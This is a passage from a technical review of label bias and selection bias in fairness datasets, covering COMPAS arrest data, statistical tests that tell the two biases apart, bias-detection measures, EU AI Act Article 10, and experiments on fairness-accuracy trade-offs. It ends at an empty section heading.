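Police activity both responds to crime records and produces them. Suppose that people commit 1,000 offences a year in each of two districts, and that the chance of an arrest is half the district's share of patrols. With patrols split 60 to 40, police make 300 arrests in one district and 200 in the other. If the department divides each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's arrests, the split stays at 60 to 40, and nobody can tell from the records that the districts have the same number of offences. If it instead sends 80% of patrols to the district with more arrests, the counts become 400 and 100, which seems to confirm the decision.

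An arrest can both select people into a dataset and label them. In the COMPAS data, people enter after an arrest, and a new arrest stands in for reoffending. If half of the defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 60% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second, the recorded reoffending rates are 30% and 20%. Selection may work in the opposite direction. If police arrest members of the first group on weaker grounds, its defendants may be less likely to reoffend than those in the second, as in Rambachan and Roth's argument. The recorded gap combines both effects, and its size does not show how much either contributes.

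*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a gap of between 12.42% and 19.01%, depending on the method, in the recorded reoffending of otherwise similar black and white people in COMPAS. It gives biased arrests as the likely cause but says this is not conclusive. Attributing the whole gap to bias means assuming that black and white people with the same features are equally likely to reoffend, which the arrest data cannot confirm. Some of the gap may be real, and *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) allows for this by reanalysing COMPAS under different assumed amounts of label bias.

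The bias in arrest labels also depends on the type of crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for offences that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. For violent crime, the racial make-up of offenders is roughly the same in victims' reports as in arrest data. Rearrest for a violent crime may therefore be a less biased label than rearrest for any offence.

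The same problem affects the arrest history that risk tools use as an input. Zilka, Butcher and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how many offences by each demographic group go unobserved and added synthetic offences to real arrest records to match those estimates. Four risk tools then in use scored black people 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people with a similar arrest record. Among people with a similar estimated crime record, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. The second range depends on the accuracy of the estimates of unseen crime, but the comparison shows how matching people on a biased record can hide a difference in treatment.

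### Selective and mismeasured outcomes in one model

Much recent work on selective labels still assumes that observed outcomes are correct. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) models a chain of decisions, such as admission to hospital and then to intensive care, and allows unrecorded signs, such as a patient's visible discomfort, to affect both the decisions and the outcome, but it treats observed outcomes as true. Valdrighi and colleagues make the same assumption, and also assume that decisions depend only on recorded features and group.

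*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) examines how much an analyst can learn about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy with fewer assumptions about selection. If a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 480 repay, the share of all applicants who would repay could be anything from 48% to 88%, depending on the 400 it refused. With no restriction on how selection works, Liu and colleagues likewise obtain a range of possible trade-offs. To get an exact answer, they must assume that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features have the same chances of each outcome, and that people with any set of features have some chance of acceptance. Even the range depends on correct labels. If the bank had recorded some people who repaid as defaulters, the true share could be above 88%.

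*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to a joint model, though its subject is city maintenance. It trains a model on both government inspectors' ratings and residents' reports. The ratings, which the model treats as the truth, cover only some neighbourhoods and types of problem. The more than 9.6 million reports cover every neighbourhood and type of problem, but they are biased because residents choose whether to report a problem. This approach requires a trusted measurement for at least some cases, and rearrest data contain none.

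## Telling the two biases apart

Recorded data can't prove bias by themselves, but an analyst who assumes something about the fair distribution can test whether a given bias could have produced them. Favier and colleagues derived what the data must look like under each of the two usual assumptions if label bias or selection bias, with fixed rates in each group, produced them. One of their invented datasets has 100 people, with women as the protected group:

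| Highest degree | Men, positive | Men, negative | Men's positive rate | Women, positive | Women, negative | Women's positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSc | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| MSc | 24 | 8 | 75% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| PhD | 21 | 0 | 100% | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| All | 45 | 18 | 71% | 10 | 27 | 27% |

For now, treat these rates as exact, as if the dataset were very large.

### Tests under equal chances at equal features

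Suppose that men and women with the same degree have the same true chance, q. Label bias turns q into θ⁺ + (1 − θ⁻ − θ⁺)q, with separate flip rates for each group. The observed chances of men and women are then both linear functions of the same q, so each is a linear function of the other (Theorem 6.6 in the paper). Writing p_M and p_W for the observed chances at a given degree:

p_W = m × p_M + c

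On a graph with one point per degree, the points would lie on a straight line. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the test requires at least three degrees. These data pass the test because the women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every degree.

Here the data also determine the flip rates, if the two rates in each group add up to less than one. No man with only a BSc has a positive label and every man with a PhD has one, which could not happen if men's labels flipped at any fixed rate above zero. For women, θ⁺ must be zero and θ⁻ must be 1/3. So 15 of the 37 women deserved a positive label, but 5 of those 15 did not get one.

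Selection bias multiplies a group's true odds by s₁/s₀. If the true odds are the same for both groups, the observed odds must be proportional (Theorem 6.8):

p_W / (1 − p_W) = α × p_M / (1 − p_M)

Here α is the women's s₁/s₀ divided by the men's. The degree data fail this test. With an MSc, the odds are 3 for men and 1 for women, so α would have to be 1/3. With a PhD, the odds are infinite for men and 2 for women, and multiplying infinite odds by a positive α cannot give 2. If every man with a PhD is qualified, then by assumption every woman with one is too, and leaving people out of the data cannot create three women with PhDs and negative labels.

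### Tests under equal base rates

Now suppose instead that the same share of men and women, π, deserve a positive label, whatever their degrees. To test for label bias, let b be a group's observed positive rate, and let M and m be its highest and lowest observed chances at any degree. Observed chances always lie between θ⁺ and 1 − θ⁻, so M is at most 1 − θ⁻ and m is at least θ⁺. Combining this with b = (1 − θ⁻)π + θ⁺(1 − π) gives

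(b − m) / (1 − m) ≤ π ≤ b / M

Each group's data confine π to an interval. If the base rates are equal, one value of π must lie in both intervals (Theorem 6.1). For men, m is 0 and M is 1, and the interval is the single value 5/7, or 71%. For women, M is 2/3, and the interval runs from 10/37 to 15/37, or 27% to 41%. The intervals don't overlap, so label bias cannot have produced these data from a population with equal base rates.

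Label bias cannot explain a gap in positive rates if each group includes some people who are certain to have a positive label and some who are certain to have a negative one. Favier and colleagues conclude that label bias is associated with uncertain predictions, and that a model's poor performance on one group may be a sign of label bias. It is a weak sign because the features may predict the outcome less well for that group, as Chen, Johansson and Sontag showed.

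Selection bias, by contrast, can never be ruled out under equal base rates (Theorem 6.3). It requires only that α equal the ratio of the two groups' overall odds, and some pair of keep probabilities always gives that ratio. Here the odds are 10/27 for women and 45/18 for men, so α is 0.148. Selection would produce this value if the data included all the men and all the unqualified women but were missing 85% of the qualified women.

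The four verdicts on the degree data are therefore:

| | Label bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances at equal features | fits, with a third of qualified women mislabelled | does not fit |
| Equal base rates | does not fit | fits, with 85% of qualified women missing |

The two remaining explanations can lead to different hiring decisions. Under label bias, a woman with an MSc has a 75% true chance of being qualified, the same as a man. Under selection bias, her observed odds of 1 correspond to true odds of 6.75, a chance of 87%. An employer who requires at least an 80% chance would reject her under label bias and hire her under selection bias. If neither assumption holds, the recorded 50% may be correct.

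### A test for both biases at once

The same reasoning extends to data with both biases. In the model with four rates, a group's observed chance is

[s₁(1 − θ⁻)q + s₀θ⁺(1 − q)] / [s₁q + s₀(1 − q)]

This is one linear function of q divided by another. Assume again that q is the same for men and women with the same features. Solving the men's equation for q and substituting the result into the women's gives a relation of the same form:

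p_W = (e × p_M + f) / (g × p_M + h)

Multiplying e, f, g and h by the same nonzero number doesn't change the formula's value, so only three of them are free. If g is zero, the formula gives the straight line of label bias. If f is zero and e equals g + h, it gives the proportional odds of selection bias.

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so data on three degrees will nearly always fit. They fit as long as the degrees rank in the same order by men's rates as by women's, without ties. This is because we can set q to 0 at the degree with the lowest rates and 1 at the one with the highest. The flip rates can then match both groups' rates at those two degrees, and some ratio of keep probabilities will match the rates at the middle degree.

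A test therefore needs a fourth profile, meaning a fourth set of features. Favier and colleagues give another dataset, built to pass the selection test:

| Highest degree | Men, positive | Men, negative | Men's positive rate | Women, positive | Women, negative | Women's positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSc | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| MSc | 30 | 40 | 43% | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| PhD | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20 | 30 | 40% |

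The curve through these three points is p_W = 2p_M / (3 − p_M). If the dataset also included people with a diploma, and 20% of the men with one had positive labels, the women's rate would have to be 14.3% to fall on the curve. Assuming equal chances at equal features, any other rate would rule out every combination of the two biases with fixed rates.

Passing the test would not reveal the rates. The following processes all reproduce the table exactly, and all predict 14.3% for the diploma. In each of them θ⁺ is zero, and the men's s₁/s₀ is set to 1:

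| Men's θ⁻ | Women's θ⁻ | Women's s₁/s₀ | True chance with an MSc | True chance with a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 43% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 57% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 86% | 100% |

Adding profiles helps only if some have more extreme rates. If 70% of men with some other qualification had positive labels, the last row would be impossible, because mislabelling half of the qualified men keeps every observed rate for men at or below 50%. Even then, the men's s₁/s₀ would still be a guess, because the relation between the two groups' rates is the same whether half of the qualified people in both groups are missing or none are.

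Assuming only equal base rates gives no test for the two biases together, because selection bias alone can explain any gap. Assuming both equal base rates and equal chances at equal features gives a stricter test, which the first degree dataset fails. Equal chances at equal features requires the men's labels to be correct and s₁/s₀ to be the same for men and women. The fair labels in the data would then be 45 positives to 18 negatives for men and 15 to 22 for women, and correcting both odds for missing people by the same factor cannot make them equal.

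### How precise the data must be

Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their tests require knowing the exact observed chance for every combination of features, which nobody does, and that some of the conditions are too strict to use unless they are relaxed. With dozens of features, most combinations match one person or none, so an analyst has to estimate the chances with a model, which introduces errors.

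The two biases can produce nearly the same data. Selection bias produced the second dataset, but label bias nearly fits it. A straight line through the BSc and MSc rates predicts that 38.9% of women with PhDs have positive labels, and the table has 40%. Even if every other rate were known exactly, the dataset would need about 8,000 women with PhDs, rather than 50, for that difference to reach two standard errors.

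As a looser check, Favier and colleagues suggest training a model, switching each person's recorded group, and correlating the scores from before and after the switch. A strong linear correlation between the scores would suggest label bias, and one between the odds would suggest selection bias. But a curved relation can also produce a strong linear correlation. For example, if a third of the qualified women are missing and men's observed chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation between men's and women's chances is 0.995. An analyst would therefore need to compare how well the two relations fit, rather than rely on a high correlation for one of them.

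All of these tests also assume that the rates depend only on group and fair label. A penalty on exam scores bends the line even when nobody is missing from the data, so an analyst could mistake the penalty for selection bias.

### Detection measures and data bias profiles

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* takes a more practical approach. It proposes three measures that an analyst can compute from a dataset without any outside information:

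- Representation difference is the other group's share of the dataset minus the protected group's share.
- Separation difference indicates label bias. It compares how well a trained model separates positives from negatives in the two groups.
- The proxy measure is the AUC of a second model that predicts people's group from their other features. A value near 1 means that removing the group column would hide very little.

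Separation difference is the average of two gaps. The first is the AUC within the other group minus the AUC within the protected group. The second is the chance that the model ranks a positive from the other group above a negative from the protected group, minus the chance that it ranks a positive from the protected group above a negative from the other group.

The paper tests the measures on tabular and medical-image datasets by removing up to 95% of the protected group, flipping up to 95% of its positive labels, or adding a feature that increasingly reveals people's group. In nearly every case, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed roughly level. On COMPAS, however, separation difference barely changed when the labels were flipped.

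The three numbers form a "data bias profile", which the paper presents as a prototype for documenting datasets and choosing remedies. Its example compares two census datasets. Adult covers income, with groups defined by marital status, and Folktables covers employment, with groups defined by race. Adult had strong proxies and a high separation difference, while Folktables had low values for both. Removing the feature most correlated with group membership made a model trained on Adult much fairer but made almost no difference on Folktables.

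Representation difference does not detect selection by outcome, because it counts people regardless of their labels. The experiments also removed people regardless of their labels. In the earlier example of malicious selection, which pushed the positive rates to 33% and 67%, 750 of the 1,000 people in each group remain, so the representation difference is zero. The measure also needs a reference point, because a minority that makes up 20% of the population has a representation difference of 0.6 even in a representative sample.

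The within-group part of separation difference distinguishes label errors from selection by outcome, at least for a fixed set of scores. Selection keeps a random sample of a group's positives and a random sample of its negatives, so it doesn't change the chance that a positive outranks a negative, which is the AUC. Label errors lower that chance by putting positives among the recorded negatives. In a group where half the people are qualified, mislabelling a fifth of the positives lowers an AUC of 0.80 to 0.75.

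Real differences between groups can also raise separation difference. Suppose that 80% of graduates and 20% of other people are qualified, that a quarter of the protected group and half of the other group are graduates, and that every label is correct. A model that ranks graduates above everyone else, with ties counted as half, has a separation difference of 0.11. The paper gives no threshold for when a separation difference is too large. According to the paper, it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

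### What outside information can settle

A representative sample of the population can reveal selection even if it has no labels, because selection by outcome usually changes the distribution of features and label bias does not. The two explanations that survived for the first degree dataset therefore imply different populations of women:

| Women's highest degree | In the data | In the population, if labels are wrong | In the population, if qualified women are missing |
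|---|---|---|---|
| BSc | 54% | 54% | 21% |
| MSc | 22% | 22% | 33% |
| PhD | 24% | 24% | 46% |

A survey of women's degrees would distinguish between label bias and selection bias without anyone assessing the women's qualifications. But a mismatch between the survey and the training data doesn't prove selection by outcome, since women with PhDs might be under-represented whether or not they are qualified. If selection by outcome is the only fault, the number of women in the population for each one in the data must be a linear function of the observed positive rate. The numbers here, 1 for a BSc, 3.9 for an MSc and 4.8 for a PhD, satisfy that condition. An unlabelled sample gives no information about wrong labels, and it can reveal selection by outcome only if the features predict the outcome.

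To measure label errors, an analyst can have experts relabel a random subset of the data. In the earlier group of 1,000, half of them qualified, 83 qualified people are missing from the data and the assessor mislabels a quarter of the remaining qualified people. Experts would find that about 18% of the recorded negatives and 7% of the recorded positives are wrong. The analyst can use these shares and the number of people with each label to calculate the flip rates, which are 0.25 for qualified people and 0.05 for unqualified people. The analyst cannot calculate the combined bias rate of 0.375 this way, because experts cannot relabel the 83 missing people.

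The sampling needs care when errors are rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) considers an AI system that labelled postings. The system should have flagged 13% of them, but it missed 55% of those. A simple random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 missed ones, spread over ten subgroups. The paper instead measures errors separately among flagged and unflagged postings in each subgroup. A fairness audit can likewise sample each combination of group and recorded label separately, at known rates.

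*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) covers audits in which ordinary reviewers check many items and an expert checks only some of them. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the reviewers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to adjust the analysis of the full dataset. In the paper's experiments, when the reviewers' labels contained usable information, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone. But experts also make mistakes, and no such method helps if the expert shares the original assessor's prejudice.

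Facebook researchers used expert relabelling to audit the people who judge whether posts break the platform's rules. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, warn against comparing raw error rates between groups, because most posts are easy to judge. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate however harshly labellers treat its borderline posts. They propose signal detection theory, a model from psychology in which each post gives the labeller an impression of some strength, and the labeller reports the post if that strength exceeds a threshold t. The strength follows one bell curve for harmless posts and another, centred d′ higher, for posts that break the rules. The error rates determine both quantities:

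t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If a share φ of the group's posts break the rules, the odds that a post exactly at the threshold breaks them are

φ / (1 − φ) × exp(t × d′ − d′² / 2)

Suppose that labellers have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups, but 20% of the first group's posts break the rules and 5% of the second's do. A borderline post then has a 29% chance of breaking the rules if it comes from the first group and an 8% chance if it comes from the second. The labellers are holding the second group to a much stricter standard, although the flip rates are identical. Comparing these implied thresholds tests whether the labellers treated the groups alike, but the result depends on the bell-curve assumption and on the expert being right.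 An analyst correcting a classifier's cutoff under the model with fixed rates still needs the flip rates.

Neither a survey nor relabelling can supply an outcome that a decision prevented, so the decision-maker has to accept some people at random. The bank in the earlier example lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 480 repay, so the share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. If the bank also lends to 40 randomly chosen applicants from the 400 it would have refused, and 20 of them repay, it can estimate the overall share at 68%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. Because they are chosen at random, the 40 tend to resemble the other refused applicants even in ways that the bank doesn't record. The bank has to accept 20 defaults to get this estimate, and in other settings the harm may be unacceptable. A court, for example, could hardly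 release randomly chosen defendants whom it considers dangerous. Random acceptance also doesn't correct label errors, so the estimate still depends on repayments being recorded correctly.

Even without random cases, an analyst can sometimes show that a decision rule could be improved. Liu and colleagues give a test for whether any possible set of missing outcomes would justify the current rule, measuring accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity. If none would, they construct a rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

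### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some developers to look for both biases. Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must suit the system's intended purpose and be "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as developers can manage. Developers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

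These obligations were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The same regulation added Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

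Article 10 specifies no test or numerical threshold. Technical standards are meant to supply such detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others were still in development.

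## How each bias affects scores and trained models

Developers who cannot tell the two biases apart in their own data still need to know how much damage each could do. To measure this, researchers take records they treat as fair, add a known bias, train classifiers on the biased records, and score the classifiers on both versions. These experiments are also relevant to an older dispute about whether a fairer classifier must be less accurate.

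### The trade-off between fairness and accuracy

A fairness constraint that worsens a classifier's fit to biased labels may improve its fit to fair ones. Many researchers have thought that fairness constraints reduce accuracy, because a constraint shrinks the set of classifiers that a training program can choose from, and the best classifier in a smaller set cannot beat the best in the full set. This argument applies only to accuracy on the labels the program is fitting.

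In the earlier dataset with wrong labels, each group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people, and the assessor has labeled 125 qualified members of the protected group as unqualified. One classifier accepts exactly the qualified people, and another reproduces the recorded labels. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of two differences between the groups, the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates.

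| Score | Accepts the qualified | Reproduces the recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 93.75% | 100% |
| Accuracy on fair labels | 100% | 93.75% |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0 | 12.5 points |
| Equalized-odds gap on recorded labels | 20 points | 0 |
| Equalized-odds gap on fair labels | 0 | 25 points |

An analyst with only the recorded labels would conclude that equal positive rates lower accuracy by six points and violate equalized odds. But the first classifier is better on every score when evaluated on the fair labels.

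Wick and colleagues argued that if the groups have equal base rates but a classifier gives them different positive rates, at least one of those positive rates must be wrong, which leaves room to improve accuracy. Equalizing the rates doesn't guarantee improvement, since a classifier that labels everyone by coin toss also gives the groups equal rates. To test the idea, they generated artificial records with a fair and a biased label for each person. They also took COMPAS, treated its recorded outcomes as the fair labels, and generated biased labels from them. Base rates differ in COMPAS, so they made another test set by leaving people out until the rates matched.

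They compared six classifiers:

- an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels;
- the same classifier trained on the fair labels, as an ideal;
- a random one that drew labels at the rates in the biased data;
- one trained on reweighed data;
- one with a penalty for unequal predictions in the training data;
- one with the same penalty, computed on separate unlabelled data.

The penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average predicted chances of a positive label. It needs no labels, so a developer can compute it on any sample of people. The fairness score was the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates, with 1 meaning demographic parity. The accuracy score was F1, averaged over the positive and negative classes and weighted by class size. F1 combines the share of predictions of a class that are right with the share of that class's members that the model finds. Each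 experiment was repeated on ten random datasets or splits.

On the biased labels, the fair classifiers sometimes did worse than the ordinary one, as earlier studies had found. On the fair labels they did better, and their lead grew as label bias increased. Wick and colleagues also ran a comparison on COMPAS with equal base rates, varying only how strongly each classifier enforced fairness. As fairness increased, accuracy fell on the biased labels and rose on the fair ones.

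Whether enforcing parity raises or lowers accuracy depends on the assumption about base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the unequal base rates in COMPAS, enforcing parity lowered accuracy on the fair labels until they had added enough label bias, and then raised it. They do not regard the findings of earlier studies as mistaken, because those studies made different assumptions about the data.

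There can be a trade-off between accuracy and equal acceptance rates even when the groups have equal base rates and the labels are correct. Suppose two groups are the same size and 40% of each is qualified. The features identify the qualified people perfectly in the first group but provide no information about who is qualified in the second. The most accurate classifier accepts 40% of the first group and nobody from the second. Equalising the acceptance rates with the least added error means accepting 40% of the second group at random, which raises the overall error from 20% to 24%. The trade-off disappears only if the features are also informative enough about both groups.

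Legast and colleagues also found no trade-off on their student records. Several corrections improved accuracy, demographic parity, equalized odds and measures of individual fairness together when the models were scored on fair data. Their design favours this outcome. They chose records with small gaps between the sexes and treated them as fair, so a correction that brings a model back towards the original labels will tend to improve all these scores.

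Strong label bias can also make a bad classifier look accurate. Favier and colleagues noticed that in the experiments by Wick and colleagues, the ordinary classifier's score on biased labels fell as label bias grew and then rose again. In a group with 500 qualified people and perfect features, the best classifier makes 125 errors on the recorded labels if the assessor mislabels a quarter of these people, and 250 if the assessor mislabels half. If the assessor mislabels three quarters, the best classifier makes 125 errors again, because it rejects everyone.

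### Overshooting under selection bias

In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and increased selection bias by making people with positive labels rarer in the protected group's training data. The test data and the unlabelled data had no selection bias.

The ordinary classifier learned the link between group and label and was unfair to the protected group. The two fair classifiers that relied on the training sample, through reweighing or the penalty, overcompensated and were unfair to the other group. As selection bias increased, both kinds of unfairness grew and accuracy fell on both the biased and the fair labels. The classifier with the penalty on unlabelled data stayed close to parity throughout. To get this result in practice, a developer would need a representative sample of people, though not their outcomes, and the groups would need to have equal base rates.

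Favier and colleagues explained the overshoot with two theorems about the fair model, meaning the one that gives everybody their true chance. Suppose a group contains two equally common profiles, with true chances of 0.8 and 0.2, so that its base rate is 50%. If half the positives are missing, the first profile loses 40% of its people and the second only 10%. The first then makes up 40% of the sample, and the group's mean true chance in the sample is

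0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

The fair model's average prediction for this group is therefore 50% in the population and 44% in the sample. If the other group's data are unbiased and its base rate is also 50%, the fair model shows a demographic parity gap of six percentage points on the biased sample.

Theorem 6.4 generalizes this. The mean true chance in the sample is below the group's base rate if s₁ is less than s₀, and above it if s₁ is greater. The two are equal if the features carry no information about the label, because selection then leaves the mix of profiles unchanged. The proof uses the curve that converts observed chances into true ones. When positives are missing, this curve bends downwards, so converting each person's chance and then averaging gives a lower figure than converting the group's average. In the example, converting the group's observed rate of 33% gives back the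 base rate of 50%, but converting the two profiles separately and averaging gives 44%.

Theorem 6.5 applies this to two groups with equal base rates. If selection favours or works against only one group, or favours one and works against the other, the fair model's gap in the biased sample cannot shrink to zero, however large the sample, as long as the features are informative in the affected group. If selection works against both groups, the two shifts may cancel.

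Better features make the problem worse. With half the positives missing, the sample average depends on how far apart the two profiles are:

| True chances of the two profiles | Fair model's average in the sample | Recorded positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 44% | 33% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 39% | 33% |
| 1 and 0 | 33% | 33% |

With perfect features, the fair model reproduces the full recorded gap of 17 points, because the people in the sample really are less qualified on average than the group they come from.

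The example with chances of 0.8 and 0.2 also shows how training can leave predictions for the protected group too low or too high. An ordinary model learns the observed chances, 67% and 11%, which average 39% in the population instead of 50%. If a parity penalty then adds 17 points to both predictions, the group's average rises to 50% in the sample but 56% in the population, so the model now favours the protected group.

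Label bias, unlike selection bias, leaves the mix of people unchanged, so any model's gap in positive prediction rates between groups is the same on biased and fair data, apart from chance. If the groups have equal base rates, a penalty that pushes this gap toward zero has the right target, but many inaccurate models also have a gap of zero.

### Scores on fair and biased test sets

Legast and colleagues measured these distortions on real student records. Boys or men are the protected group in all four of their datasets, since they passed slightly less often:

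| Dataset | Students | Protected share | Protected group's pass rate minus the other group's | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese course | 649 | 41% | −5.7 points | 85% |
| Portuguese course, balanced | 532 | 50% | 0 | 81% |
| Open University, STEM course | 7,040 | 82% | −2.5 points | 48% |
| Open University, social science course | 7,632 | 12% | −2.6 points | 49% |

They made the balanced version by randomly removing girls who had passed. They then gave each dataset either label bias, as a penalty on the score, or one of three kinds of selection bias (random, self-selection or malicious), and increased each bias in steps. They trained neural networks, decision trees and random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and tested each model on both versions of the same test set. They focused on the random forests because these were the most accurate and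 stable.

They measured accuracy, the demographic parity gap, the equalized-odds gap and two scores of individual fairness. Consistency compares each person's prediction with the predictions for the five most similar people. The generalized entropy index measures how unequally a model distributes benefits, counting 2 for a person it wrongly accepts, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a person it wrongly rejects.

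Label bias distorted accuracy, the equalized-odds gap and the entropy index because all three use the labels. The biased test set always made the entropy index look better than it was. Demographic parity and consistency did not change because they use only predictions.

Selection bias distorted all five scores, but never as much as label bias did at its worst. Self-selection made models look fairer to the protected group than they were, because the men who remained were better qualified than men in general. Malicious selection had the opposite effect.

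Consistency and the equalized-odds gap changed least under selection. For the equalized-odds gap, this is expected in theory under malicious selection, which depends only on group and label and so leaves the true and false positive rates the same on average. The gap's small changes in that case probably reflect chance in a smaller test set. Self-selection depends on the score, so it can change these rates.

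An auditor who trusts the labels but suspects that the sample was selected by outcome can therefore give more weight to equalized odds than to demographic parity. Demographic parity should get more weight if the auditor trusts the sample but suspects the labels. Neither score is reliable if both the sample and the labels are in doubt.

### Damage to trained models

In the same experiments, label bias severely harmed accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness when Legast and colleagues trained models without any correction. In the social science course, the overall scores barely changed because the penalty affected fewer than 12% of the students, but the gaps between the sexes widened. Overall accuracy can therefore barely change even when label bias seriously harms a small group.

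Random selection had little effect beyond shrinking the dataset. The effect was slightly larger on the original Portuguese records, where girls already passed more often, so removing boys changed the overall pass rate.

Self-selection and malicious selection change the distribution within a group, but they also had little effect on the two Open University datasets until malicious selection became extreme. To test whether good features explained this, Legast and colleagues cut the features from 17 to nine, dropping measures of online activity such as the number of logins. Both kinds of selection then did clear damage. Self-selection also reduced fairness in the two small Portuguese datasets, as did malicious selection once it passed a threshold, which was higher in the balanced version.

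This pattern fits Blum and Stangl's analysis, in which good features protect a learner much more against selection bias than against wrong labels. The forests used sex as a feature more often under selection bias, but this had little effect on their predictions as long as the other features were strong.

However, the strengths of the two biases are measured in different units. On a 20-mark exam, a label-bias strength of 0.5 takes five marks from every member of the group, while a selection strength of 0.5 removes half of its members, or half of those with the targeted label. The experiments show that label bias did more harm across the ranges tested, but they don't show how much selection is equivalent to a given number of wrong labels.

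### Representation and label quality

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares the two biases on a more similar scale and on more varied data. One set of experiments removes a random share of the protected group from the training data, and another changes a share of the group's positive labels to negative. Both leave the test data unchanged. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap, which is the other group's true positive rate minus the protected group's, in percentage points. The results are averages over ten runs, using logistic regression for the first six rows and neural networks for the images.

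| Dataset and groups | No added bias | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | 80% of positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 62 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Crime in US communities, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 62 |
| Folktables, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
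| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Skin photographs, skin tone | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 |

Removing 20% of the group (not shown) never changed the gap by more than 3 points, while flipping the labels of 20% of its positives raised the gap by up to 13 points.

The models did not have group as an input, so the harm depended partly on how well other features predicted it. The gap rose most in both versions of Adult, the crime data and the X-rays, where a second model could predict group with an AUC of at least 0.93. In COMPAS and Folktables, the AUC was below 0.70. Removing the features of Adult that best predicted group, one at a time, weakened the effect of flipped labels on the gap.

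A model can become worse for everyone while its equal-opportunity gap barely changes. With 80% of positives flipped, the gap on COMPAS was only four points wider than at the start, but the true positive rate had fallen from 68% to 11% in the protected group and from 85% to 33% in the other. The model could not easily tell the groups apart, so the wrong labels lowered the rate in both. With all the protected group's positives flipped, a different model, a support vector classifier, accepted nobody, so its gap was zero.

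These results go against a common explanation of algorithmic discrimination, that a model serves a group badly because its training data includes too few of that group's members. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* concludes that researchers have overemphasised representation in training data and should pay more attention to labels. It also cautions against treating the findings as a reason to neglect inclusion.

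The detailed results support that warning. In Adult, removing 80% of the women from the training data hardly mattered, but removing the rest did. With random forests, the true positive rate for women fell from 54% to 52% after the first removal and to 34% after the second. Removing all unmarried people instead raised their rate from 35% to 51%. A model trained without examples from a group applies the rule it learned from others, and a developer needs data from the group to find out whether that rule works for them.

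The conclusion also covers only random removal, which the cutoff formula suggests is the least harmful kind of under-representation. Legast and colleagues studied self-selection and malicious selection, and showed that who is missing can matter a great deal when features are weak.

Legast and colleagues found cases where leaving the protected group out of training helped. In the Open University data with weak features, models trained without any men were at least as good overall as models trained on the original fair data, and better than many trained on self-selected men. Under malicious selection, leaving the men out kept group gaps near zero. But leaving out the protected group reduced accuracy in the small Portuguese datasets, where too few girls remained to learn from.

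*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends using scarce, carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group for testing before training. A test set can be fairly small. With 400 qualified people from each group and true positive rates near 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups' rates is about 5.5 points.

### Which corrections help

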